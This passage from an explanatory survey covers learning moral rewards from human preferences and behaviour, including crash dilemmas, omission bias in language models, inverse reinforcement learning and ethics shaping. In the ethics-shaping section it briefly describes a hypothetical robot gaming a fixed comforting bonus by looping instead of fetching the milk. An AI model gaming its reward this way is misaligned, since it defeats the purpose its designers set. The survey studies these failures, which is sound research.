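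These were hypothetical answers on questionnaires, so they are weak evidence of how anybody would steer. But if the pattern carries over to crashes, a reward fitted to people's own choices would more strongly favour sacrificing one person to save several than a reward fitted to the same people's ratings. It would also depend more on the personalities of the people in the sample. It isn't obvious which reward a car should learn. People may judge more impartially when they are not the ones acting, but they may also disapprove of something they would think necessary if they had to decide.

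Longer clips create another problem, because raters may judge the player's decisions as well as the outcome. Suppose a player loses two points in each of two clips, once from a hopeless position and once by throwing away an easy win. The usual method adds up the rewards in each clip, so it treats the clips as equally good. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed using regret instead, which is how far the player fell short of the best he could have done from where he started. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes regret as the better model of real human preferences.

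*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two methods agree when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the game and have outcomes that don't depend on chance. Most crash dilemmas meet these conditions. A clip from the middle of *Papers, Please* does not, and a rater might prefer an officer who refused a bribe and was unlucky to one who took it and got away with it.

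Some raters prefer not to choose between two outcomes. Christiano and colleagues dropped every pair that a rater called incomparable, which loses little information when the task is teaching a robot to walk. In moral cases, refusing to choose can be a considered answer. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked 132 people to choose between two kidney patients in 40 cases each, then fine-tuned language models to copy those choices directly, without a reward model. The best model's accuracy on new cases rose from 58% to 77%. When people could also choose to flip a coin, it rose from 45% to only 66%. The fine-tuned models mostly chose the coin in cases where people had not, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where people had.

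### Inside the Ethical Decision Head

The Ethical Decision Head, the crash-dilemma system from the first section, applies this whole pipeline. Mbrice and colleagues, who published it in August 2026, describe each of their 200 scenarios with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its lane position, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians stand in each direction. The agent's reward is

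R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned

where R_base encodes the hand-written safety constraints and R_learned is the output of a Bradley–Terry reward model. Before adding the two terms, the program rescales the learned scores and cuts off anything beyond 3 in either direction, so the weight of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of human concern.

The researchers trained on 160 scenarios and tested on the other 40. They scored an action as correct if it hit the fewest pedestrians. That action was swerving left in 100 of the 200 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

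| Policy | Agreement with the casualty rule |
|---|---|
| Always swerve right | 20% of all 200 scenarios |
| Always stay | 30% of all 200 scenarios |
| Always swerve left | 50% of all 200 scenarios |
| Trained with human preferences | 42.5% in testing |
| Trained without them | 90.3% at its peak |

An agent that always swerved left would therefore probably have done better than the one trained on human preferences. The 42.5% is only 17 of the 40 test scenarios, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 29% to 58%.

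The 90.3% can't be a share of 40 scenarios, because 36 correct answers make 90% and 37 make 92.5%. It doesn't match a whole number out of 160 or 200 either, so it may be an average over several evaluations during training. It is also the agent's highest score, whereas the 42.5% comes from the end of training, which makes the 90.3% look better by comparison. These differences can't explain the whole gap, but they make 48 percentage points an unreliable measure of how much learning from people's choices lowered the agent's accuracy.

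It is less surprising that an agent can learn a rule written into its reward. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to steer a small language model towards named moral theories, and the model's alignment with utilitarianism on unfamiliar dilemmas rose from about 0.21 to 0.96. Alignment with deontology reached only 0.66, and training for virtue ethics brought no improvement.

### Did the raters teach self-sacrifice?

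Mbrice and colleagues think the agent learned self-sacrifice from its raters. As evidence, they report that it departed from minimising casualties in this way in about half of the scenarios. But the agent never swerved left, which would have minimised casualties in half of them. If it had just lost the ability to swerve left, it would have departed from the rule at least that often, whatever the raters thought about sacrifice.

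The scoring makes the explanation harder to accept. The correct answer counts only pedestrians, so a car that drives into a wall to spare them agrees with the rule even if its passengers die. A preference for self-sacrifice should therefore have raised the agent's score in many cases. An aversion to redirecting harm would lower it, since the rule requires a swerve in 140 of the 200 scenarios. But that aversion would discourage swerves in both directions equally, and the agent did swerve right.

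The raters' picks would be the best evidence of their preference, but Mbrice and colleagues don't report how many pairs the two people compared or how often they chose inaction or sacrifice. They instead infer the preference from the trained agent's behaviour. Even the individual picks wouldn't show which consideration decided each choice, a weakness of pairwise labels that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

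Mbrice and colleagues also report overfitting: during training, the reward model's scores levelled off while the true casualty measure kept getting worse. They had already reduced how often the reward model was updated, from every 10 rounds of policy training to every 50, to limit overfitting. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent faithfully learned what the raters valued, because an overfitted model has learned chance patterns in the sample. Never swerving left looks more like one of those patterns than something the raters valued.

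Their comparison can't identify the cause, because removing the human feedback also removed the reward model. The same algorithm learned to use all three actions without them, so the algorithm is unlikely to be the cause, but it could still be either the raters' preferences or the way the reward model fitted them. Christiano and colleagues had a suitable control, a program that answered every comparison according to the true reward, which they used alongside human raters. If Mbrice and colleagues had trained their reward model on answers generated from the casualty rule, and the agent had still never swerved left, they could have ruled out the raters' preferences as the cause.

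### How a preference for inaction enters the reward

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. It could well pass into a learned reward, even if the Ethical Decision Head doesn't show that it did. Suppose a reward model scores each outcome as

r = −a × (people hit) − b × (1 if the car swerved, otherwise 0)

In the invented dilemma, staying hits two people and swerving hits one, so the reward for swerving is higher by a − b. The fitted value of a − b is 0.85. These choices alone don't show whether people have a weak concern for lives or a strong one offset by reluctance to act. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes the same ambiguity in standard sacrificial dilemmas, where the utilitarian answer is also the one that requires action.

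A mirrored dilemma separates a, the weight of one person in the road, from b, the players' reluctance to swerve. The car is now heading for one person, and swerving would hit two, so the reward for staying is higher than the reward for swerving by a + b. If 95 of 100 players stay, a + b = ln(95/5) = 2.94. Combined with the result of the first dilemma, this makes a about 1.90 and b about 1.05. In this example, the reluctance to swerve counts more than half as much as a person in the road.

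The agent still swerves to hit one person instead of two. But suppose it has an even chance of hitting one pedestrian if it stays on course, and could swerve onto an empty road. Staying has an expected score of −0.95 and swerving −1.05, so it stays. Hardly any players would want this. They were reluctant to redirect harm onto somebody, but because every swerve in the data had hit someone, the reward model learned a penalty for swerving itself.

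Language models offer some evidence on whether human ratings have this effect in practice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and tended to answer "no" however a question was phrased. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the version without chat training did not. Neither did Centaur, the model from the last section that copies choices in psychology experiments.

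Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted. This suggests that something in chat training caused them, but not necessarily the raters' own omission bias. Chat training also includes example answers and company policies on avoiding harm, and people who rate a chatbot's replies are seldom choosing between two acts in a dilemma. The people in the experiments didn't share the bias towards "no", so the models can't simply have copied it from them.

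*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) makes a narrower comparison between models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. After this training, the larger models generally reasoned more from rules and duties, while the smallest model did so less. Yet the training consistently made models more inclined to save the larger group, the opposite of what Mbrice and colleagues believe their raters taught.

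*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of models, with 218 scenarios that each have two mirrored versions. In one version of a scenario, a friend will put down an injured deer only if told to. In the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" to both questions lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, so it must be favouring inaction. The rate of such answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In all three families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. Lee and colleagues had picked scenarios likely to provoke the bias, and the average rate was 30%, compared with 17% in random selections from their whole pool. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is consistent, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions 23% of the time.

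### What a larger study would need

A proper test of Mbrice and colleagues' claim would begin with mirrored crashes. Each rater would see a car heading for two people with one person to the side, and later a car heading for one person with two to the side.

| Two ahead, one to the side | One ahead, two to the side | What the rater seems to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Stay | Hitting fewer people |
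| Stay | Stay | Inaction |
| Swerve | Swerve | Action |
| Stay | Swerve | Hitting more people, or a careless answer |

Self-sacrifice needs its own scenarios, in which one option kills the passengers and the scoring counts their deaths. Swapping left and right in every scenario would show whether the agent had merely stopped using one of its actions, because otherwise its choices should swap too.

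The study would also need many more raters, because thousands of extra comparisons from the same two people would only describe those two more precisely. Raters should see some pairs twice so that the researchers can measure how often they contradict themselves, and the researchers should publish the raters' choices. A second group could usefully choose the car's action instead of judging recorded crashes, because the questionnaire studies suggest that this group would more often sacrifice one person to save several.

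The researchers would train at least three versions of the agent: one with a reward model fitted to people's choices, one with the same reward model fitted to choices generated from the casualty rule, and one with no reward model. They would train each version several times from different random starting points, then test all of them on the same new scenarios. With 40 test scenarios, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take nearly 400 scenarios.

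## Inferring a reward from how people play

Training a reward model requires people to compare outcomes, but most game logs contain only what each player did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from those actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000 as finding the reward function that a person's behaviour maximises, given measurements of that behaviour over time. They assumed that the player is an expert who always acts optimally. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this assumption turns the observed behaviour into constraints on the reward, since no other way of playing could have scored higher under the right function.

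### From constraints to probabilities

In an invented example, a cook has time for one of three plans in a short round. He can deliver two soups, deliver one soup and give an onion to a struggling neighbour, or wander about and do neither.

| Plan | Soups delivered | Onions given away | Players out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 2 | 0 | 70 |
| Help | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Wander | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a round. The learner summarises each trajectory by counting features, which here are the soups delivered and the onions given away, and scores it with a weighted sum:

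R = w_soup × (soups delivered) + w_onion × (onions given away)

If a player who helps is acting optimally, one soup and one onion must be worth at least as much as two soups, so w_onion is at least as large as w_soup. But weights of zero also satisfy this constraint, because every plan is then equally good. (A later section covers proofs that many reward functions fit the same play.) Early methods chose among the possible rewards by a rule of thumb, such as preferring the one under which the observed behaviour scored furthest above the alternatives. Such a rule doesn't help here, because all hundred players are optimal only if both weights are zero.

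Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a learner can perform well without finding the true reward weights. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average feature counts earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. If the features are soups delivered and onions given away, an agent that matches the players' average counts of both does as well as they did by their own standards.

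In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy form, which allows for players who are inconsistent or make mistakes. In a game without chance events, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over every possible trajectory. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from the last section.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded play most likely. The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the difference between two feature counts, which gives the update

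w ← w + α × (average count in the log − average count the model predicts)

where α sets the size of the step. With both weights at zero, the three plans are equally likely, so the model predicts 1 soup and 0.33 onions per round. The players averaged 1.65 soups and 0.25 onions. If α is 1, the first update moves the soup weight to 0.65 and the onion weight to −0.08. The onion weight falls at first because a cook who chose at random would give away more onions than the players did. As the soup weight rises, the model begins to predict too little giving, and the onion weight climbs again. The weights settle at 1.32 for a soup and 0.29 for an onion, where the predicted counts match the players'.

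The inferred reward for giving away an onion is therefore about a fifth of the reward for a soup, even though most players never gave one away. Helping meant giving up a soup, but players still helped five times as often as they wandered.

These weights also predict how players would act in other kitchens. About 55% would help if a helper could still deliver two soups, and 8% would if a helper could deliver none. A clone trained in the first kitchen could only repeat the 25% rate from that kitchen. However, the predictions assume that players care only about soups and onions.

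Real games have too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, estimates how often that policy visits each state, and compares this with how often the players visited it. If a neural network computes the reward, the difference becomes the error signal that adjusts the network.

### Two kitchens and a bridge

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied this method to a game in which helping the other player lowered one's own score. They adapted the simplified *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues had used to study cooperation, but gave each of the two chefs a separate half of the kitchen and a separate score. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The left-hand chef has onions close to the stove, while the right-hand chef has to walk much farther. The left-hand chef can save the other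 the trip by putting an onion on a square between the two halves, called the cooperation bridge, but this takes time the chef could have spent making soup.

Each participant played three rounds, on the easy side in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the hard side in Round 2. The other chef was always a program, though participants didn't know this. When the program had the hard side, it displayed an exclamation mark as a call for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed. When it had the easy side, it gave onions to a randomly chosen half of the participants and never helped the rest.

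The 300 participants lived in the United States, and 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latino culture in the United States as more collectivist. In Round 1, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants 0.14. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, respectively). Based on the reported test statistic, group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation between players. By Round 3, the difference was no longer significant.

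*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint of the study, reports in a footnote that gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8% of the variance in sharing. The main text of the published article omits this figure. The preprint's supplement reports that men shared more than women in Round 1, and that this difference was about twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. According to the published article, 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants, so part of the raw gap between the groups probably reflects gender. The preprint reports that Latino participants still shared significantly more after controlling for gender, age and politics. However, the training data were the groups' recorded play, without any correction for these factors.

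One minute with a generous partner affected how much players gave away about as much as their background did. Participants whom the program had helped in Round 2 gave away about twice as many onions per soup in Round 3 as in Round 1, while the others hardly changed. Oliveira and colleagues trained only on Round 1. If they had used Round 3, which took place a few minutes later, they might well have inferred different values for the same people.

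The averages are also hard to reconcile with the training data. From Round 1, the researchers extracted 2,958 traces, each running from when a player picks up an onion to when it goes into the player's pot or onto the bridge. In 476 of them the onion went to the bridge. The other 2,482 onions would make at most 827 soups, so the players together gave away at least 0.57 onions per soup, about three times the reported average. An average of individual ratios can differ from the ratio of the totals, and a few players who shared a lot and cooked little could produce some of this gap. The direction of the group difference may be unaffected, but "onions per soup" clearly depends on how well people cook. A player who gives away one onion scores 0.5 after delivering two soups and 0.2 after delivering five.

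### The rewards it learned

Oliveira and colleagues trained four reward functions: one on the Latino players' traces, one on the White players', one on all the traces that ended at the bridge, and one on all those that ended at the player's own pot. Each reward function was a small neural network with 18 hand-picked inputs. These described the agent's position and direction, and whether there were onions on the bridge, in the pot or in either chef's hands.

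If an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the learned value of the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. Latino participants did share more than White participants, but only 1.7 times as much, while the learned value is 3.4 times as large. The researchers trained only one reward function on each dataset, so it isn't clear how much these values would change with another sample of players. They could find out by repeating the training on random subsets of each group.

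Oliveira and colleagues used a sharing ratio to measure how altruistic each reward function was. They took recorded trajectories of people sharing and cooking, scored every step with the learned reward, and divided the average score for sharing by the average for cooking. The ratio was highest for the reward trained only on sharing, followed by the Latino, White and cooking-only rewards.

They write that an agent with a higher ratio behaves more altruistically, but the ratio doesn't measure how any agent behaves. Suppose one reward function gives sharing 0.8 times the score of cooking and another gives it 0.6. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring option will cook every time under both and never give its neighbour onions. Counting how often trained agents put onions on the bridge would have tested the claim directly. The supplementary material shows trained agents only in example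 trajectories, one in which the agent trained on Latino players shares and one in which the agent trained on White players cooks.

### New kitchens and a new game

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that supervised imitation would also have produced agents that reflect each group's average behaviour. Their case for the method therefore depends heavily on whether the rewards generalise to situations nobody has played.

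They first tested the rewards in six new layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the layouts, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino group's reward had the higher sharing ratio in all six. This is weaker evidence than six separate confirmations, because the same two reward functions produced every result. A function that puts more value on onions reaching the other chef will tend to score sharing higher wherever there is a bridge. No people played the new layouts, so the test can't show whether Latino and White participants would behave differently there.

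The second test was a game about money called Keep or Donate. At each of 100 steps, the agent either keeps its savings or donates one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents spend 1 or 2 units per step, averaging 1.2. The agent's irregular salary averages about 1.25 units per step, so it barely breaks even before donating, while the poorer agent earns about 0.25. The researchers manually replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". They carried over the values of 0.27, 0.08 and 1, added a penalty of 1 for running out of money, and trained new agents on the resulting reward.

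This time they counted actions, and the agent with the Latino group's values donated more often. Both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The two agents differed only in how much they were rewarded for the other's having money, so the one with the larger reward was expected to donate more. The test shows that a learned value can produce sensible behaviour in a new setting once somebody has decided what it corresponds to there, but not that the values themselves transfer between situations, because no participants played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having people play it, and say that a mismatch between people and agents would mean the agents were culturally misaligned. They mention an experiment in which Maasai men played the trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

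### The case for learning by observation

Oliveira and colleagues compare their agent to a child, who learns a community's values by watching and taking part, mostly without explicit instruction. They think a universal moral code for machines would be difficult to write because norms differ between cultures and change over time, whereas an agent that continues to observe people could adapt. They contrast their approach with the Moral Machine, which relies on explicit judgments about what a car should do. They also argue that a reward built from readable features is easier to inspect than a large neural network, so an administrator could periodically check how much weight the system gives to helping.

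One strength of their data is that players thought they were helping or ignoring another person, and had no obvious reason to perform for a machine. But the stakes were very low, because participants received a flat payment (about $2 on the main recruitment site) however many soups they delivered, so those who helped gave up only points. The researchers acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

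A harder problem is that people don't endorse everything they do. A player who ignored the exclamation mark may have been selfish, or may have been too busy to notice it, and would perhaps be sorry to have a machine copy the omission. Oliveira and colleagues also warn that an agent could pick up a community's prejudices as easily as its generosity, and propose filters on what it learns and does. Someone would have to decide what to filter out, which brings back some of the explicit moral judgment that observation was supposed to avoid. (A later section discusses whether to train one agent per group or one for everybody.)

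### Separating what people want from how they treat others

In the kitchen study, one number covered a player's whole attitude to the other chef's onions. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, split a person's reward into two parts. When two people play, the reward of person 1 is

R₁ = r₁ + λ₁ × r₂

where r₁ is what person 1 wants for himself, r₂ is what person 2 wants, and λ₁ is person 1's altruism. At λ₁ = 1, he cares about the other person as much as himself. At 0 he is indifferent, and at −1 he values harming the other as much as benefiting himself.

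It is difficult to infer both parts from one pair of people. A chef who stands in front of the cooking pot may like standing there, or may want to obstruct a partner who enjoys cooking. If the next partner cares only about deliveries, a spiteful chef should move to the delivery counter, while one who likes the spot should stay. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under certain conditions, observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to identify λ exactly. Their model assumes that each person knows what the others want and is equally altruistic towards all of them, which seems doubtful for strangers in an online game.

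They tested the idea on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games, measuring error on a scale where random guessing would be expected to score 1. Their best method first infers the agents' policies, then looks for rewards that would make those policies close to optimal. Observing several groups instead of one reduced its error on altruism from 0.35 to 0.02. A second method's error fell only from 0.06 to 0.04, so the benefit of extra groups depends a lot on the algorithm.

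They then simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. One liked delivering soup, one liked cooking it, and one liked both. The method used 1,000 trajectories to learn what each chef wanted, and the researchers built a partner whose altruism they could set to any level. Increasing it helped the human-like chef working with this partner almost as much as if the partner had known the chef's true wants. A rival method had observed only one pair. Increasing the intended altruism of the partner built with that method did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was trying to help with the wrong thing.

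In dilemma games, this method could let a designer use rude or selfish players to find out what people want, then choose a higher λ for the agent so that it doesn't copy how those players treat one another. However, every demonstration in these experiments came from a simulated agent that followed the model's assumptions.

### Giving the weights names

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to learn rewards that refer to recognisable values, such as efficiency or sustainability. First, people compare trajectories by one value at a time, and a network learns a separate reward for each value. The comparisons are graded, so they record how much better one trajectory is, which ordinary pairwise choices do not. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers the weights a particular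 agent puts on those values from its behaviour.

In one example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency, the value he cares about more.

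The first of the two tests comes close to a moral dilemma. A simulated firefighter in a burning high-rise has to balance professionalism, which includes not entering without proper equipment, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible whatever the danger. The method recovered the weights on these two values almost perfectly. For an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800.

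The second test used routes through part of Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One agent's weights for these were 0, 0.33 and 0.67 respectively, and the method estimated them as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These estimates still produced practically the same routes. Fast roads in this network also save fuel, so the agent's routes gave little evidence of whether it was weighting time or the environment. An official reading the estimates would wrongly conclude that the agent gave sustainability some weight, and might expect it to accept a slower road that saved fuel.

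All the agents were simulated, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's study. In the second step, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also gave the algorithm each agent's exact policy instead of a limited sample of its behaviour, which is far more information than any log of human play contains. They assume that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. This may be reasonable for fuel consumption, but people who argue about fairness often disagree about what is fair.

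### When the player is teaching

All of these methods assume that people act as they would if no machine were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that this assumption rules out teaching. Quickly making a cup of coffee is a poor way to show a robot how to make one, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. They also noted that a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would want coffee for itself.

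Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning addresses both problems by treating learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and updates its beliefs as it watches the person act. Because the robot is always trying to get the person what they want, it has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach.

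Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that assumed the person was ignoring it would infer that θ was somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, for a combined total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51, so the person gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. The person does better by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, but a person acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

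The researchers also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator also visited a second good area. Across 500 randomly generated reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations. In a follow-up, the robot learned best when it modelled the demonstrator as moderately reliable. It learned nothing when it modelled the demonstrator as random, and when it modelled the demonstrator as perfect, it couldn't distinguish between reward functions with the same best path.

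Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had no human participants, but they predicted that experienced users would give demonstrations meant to teach. Treiman and colleagues later found that people playing ultimatum games changed their choices to train an AI, even without prior experience. A responder who refuses an offer of $4 so that a machine learns to offer $5 is doing much the same as the person who makes one paperclip and one staple. A learner that accounted for this teaching would not infer from the refusal that the responder prefers nothing to $4.

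However, the theory fits those games imperfectly. It assumes that the person and the machine have the same goal, but a machine that makes offers on its owner's behalf earns more when responders accept less. The theory's ideal teacher also works out how each action will change the robot's beliefs, whereas Treiman and colleagues concluded in 2025 that people who train an AI rely on intuition.

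## Adding learned human conduct to an agent's task reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover everything a person cares about. Many agents need less, because their designers can write a reward for the task itself. Specifying everything the agent should avoid along the way is harder. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the example of an agent that robs a pharmacy to get a drug because it is rewarded only for getting the drug.

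Wu and Lin propose that the designer write only the task reward and take the limits from records of ordinary behaviour. The people recorded need not be doing the agent's task. A shopping robot could learn the limits from recordings of people wandering around a commercial district, which are easier to collect than recordings of people shopping efficiently.

### From counts to penalties

Ethics shaping, as they call the method, starts by counting how often people took each action in each state. It turns the counts into a human policy:

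P_human(a) ∝ C^(times people took a) × (1 − C)^(times they took anything else)

C is the confidence placed in each record, and Wu and Lin set it at 0.95. When there are two actions, an action with one more record in its favour than the other has a probability of 95%, and an action with two more has a probability of 99.7%.

This formula assumes that each state has one correct action and treats every choice as a vote on which it is, so its probabilities differ from the shares of people who took each action. In the invented crash dilemma, where 70 players swerved and 30 stayed, a clone would stay with probability 0.3, but the formula makes the probability of staying practically zero (odds of 19⁴⁰ to 1 against). It can therefore penalise an action that three in ten people take, although Wu and Lin want to penalise what people almost never do.

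The next step compares the human policy with the agent's current one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_agent(a) × ln(P_agent(a) / P_human(a))

D is zero when the policies match and grows as the agent takes actions that are very unlikely under the human policy. Suppose the human policy assigns probability 0.99 to walking around a baby on the floor and 0.01 to walking over it. If the agent does each half the time, D is 1.61. If it walks around the baby nine times in ten, D is 0.14.

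The program then adds one of three amounts to the task reward:

- −c_n × D, if the action's human probability is below a threshold near zero and the agent takes it more often than that
- +c_p × D, if the action's human probability is above a high threshold and the agent takes it less often than that
- 0 in all other cases

The designer chooses c_n and c_p, which set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. Where there are no records, every action has the same human probability, so the agent just pursues its task.

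D measures how far the agent's behavior departs from people's, not how much harm it does. Wu and Lin want records of people with many different goals, so that habits tied to any one goal cancel out. But people also share habits unrelated to ethics, such as keeping to one side of a path, and an agent that broke one of these could receive as large a penalty as one that hurt somebody.

### Tests in a room and on a road

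In the first of three tests, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. It gets 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every other step. There are 16 babies on the grid, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by entering its square and hurts a quiet baby by doing the same, but neither effect changes the task reward.

The second test is a driving game with injured cats in some lanes. The car loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. In the third test, elderly people with dementia stand in the traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their positions.

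Wu and Lin generated all of the "human" data with random walks that followed ethical rules, rather than collecting any from people. In the grid, the simulated people avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones, each with probability 0.95. In the second test, they prioritized avoiding cats over avoiding collisions. Few real drivers would do this, although the cats were meant to stand in for injured people.

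With ethics shaping, the robot walked over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, even more than the simulated people did. It learned to reach the milk about as quickly as it did without shaping. The car hit significantly fewer cats with no significant increase in collisions. It also rescued significantly more people, though its driving score fell slightly. Wu and Lin averaged these results over 150 to 1,000 runs.

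The tests show that the method can pass on rules present in the data, but not that records of real people contain such rules clearly enough to learn. The grid is also an easy case. It has 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, and Wu and Lin expected that on some of them the robot could avoid the quiet babies and comfort many of the crying ones, so it would not have to choose between kindness and a short route.

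### The price of a detour

Suppose instead that every 18-step route crosses one quiet baby and that the shortest harmless route takes four more steps. For simplicity, the penalty for crossing the baby is fixed and there is no discounting.

| Route | Task reward | With a penalty of 3 | With a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 steps, over the baby | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 22 steps, around the baby | −1 | −1 | −1 |

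With a penalty of 3 points, the robot still walks over the baby, because it would lose 4 points by taking the detour. With a penalty of 5, it takes the detour. If another designer wanted the milk sooner and subtracted 2 points per step, the detour would lose the robot 8 points and it would walk over the baby again. The designer of the task reward therefore also determines how large the penalty must be to protect the baby, perhaps without noticing.

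In ethics shaping, the penalty also shrinks as the agent improves. With c_n at 3.1, a robot that walks over the baby half the time would lose 5 points for doing so, but one that does it one time in ten would lose only 0.45. Walking over the baby would then be worthwhile again, so the robot would probably start doing it more often again. Keeping the penalty at 4 for the better-behaved robot would require a c_n of about 28.

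Wu and Lin reported the best results they found across different values of c_n and c_p. Someone has to judge which values are best, so even a designer who hoped to avoid considering the babies would have to count how many the robot hurt.

### Why the best policy has to change

Engineers more often use reward shaping to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot small rewards for getting closer to its goal. In that case they don't want the extra term to change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to guarantee this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds

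F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. With γ at 1, every potential along a route appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. All routes start in the same state, and the potential of the final state is 0, so the extra term adds the same total to every route. Discounting doesn't change this result.

If the quiet baby's square had a potential of −5, the robot would lose 5 points on entering it and get them back on leaving. The route over the baby would still score higher, 3 to −1. Ethics shaping is meant for cases where the task reward makes a harmful policy the best one, so it must be able to change which policy is best.

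Ng and colleagues also proved that only terms of this form are safe in every environment. Without that guarantee, an added term can reward behaviour nobody intended. If the robot got a fixed bonus of 3 points each time it comforted a crying baby, it could keep stepping away and back, losing 2 points but gaining 1 overall on each lap, and never fetch the milk. Wu and Lin's bonus stops once the agent takes the action as often as the human policy does, which should limit this problem.

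### Switching between two policies

A designer can also keep the task and the limits in separate policies. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) tried this on the video game *Pac-Man*. The player's character eats dots in a maze while ghosts hunt it. Swallowing one of two capsules makes the ghosts scared for 40 frames, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The agent's task was to score highly, and the limit it had to learn was not to eat ghosts.

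The researchers trained a task policy on the ordinary score. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts, and trained a constraint policy on the inferred reward. On its own, the task policy averaged 1,676 points out of a maximum of about 2,170. The constraint policy averaged 1,269 and ate a ghost about once in 33 games.

A third component, the orchestrator, decides at each moment which policy controls the character. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which of several options pays best in each situation. Its reward for picking a policy is

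λ × (constraint reward + γV_C) + (1 − λ) × (task reward + γV_R)

where V_C and V_R estimate what the next state is worth under the constraint policy and the task policy. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1.

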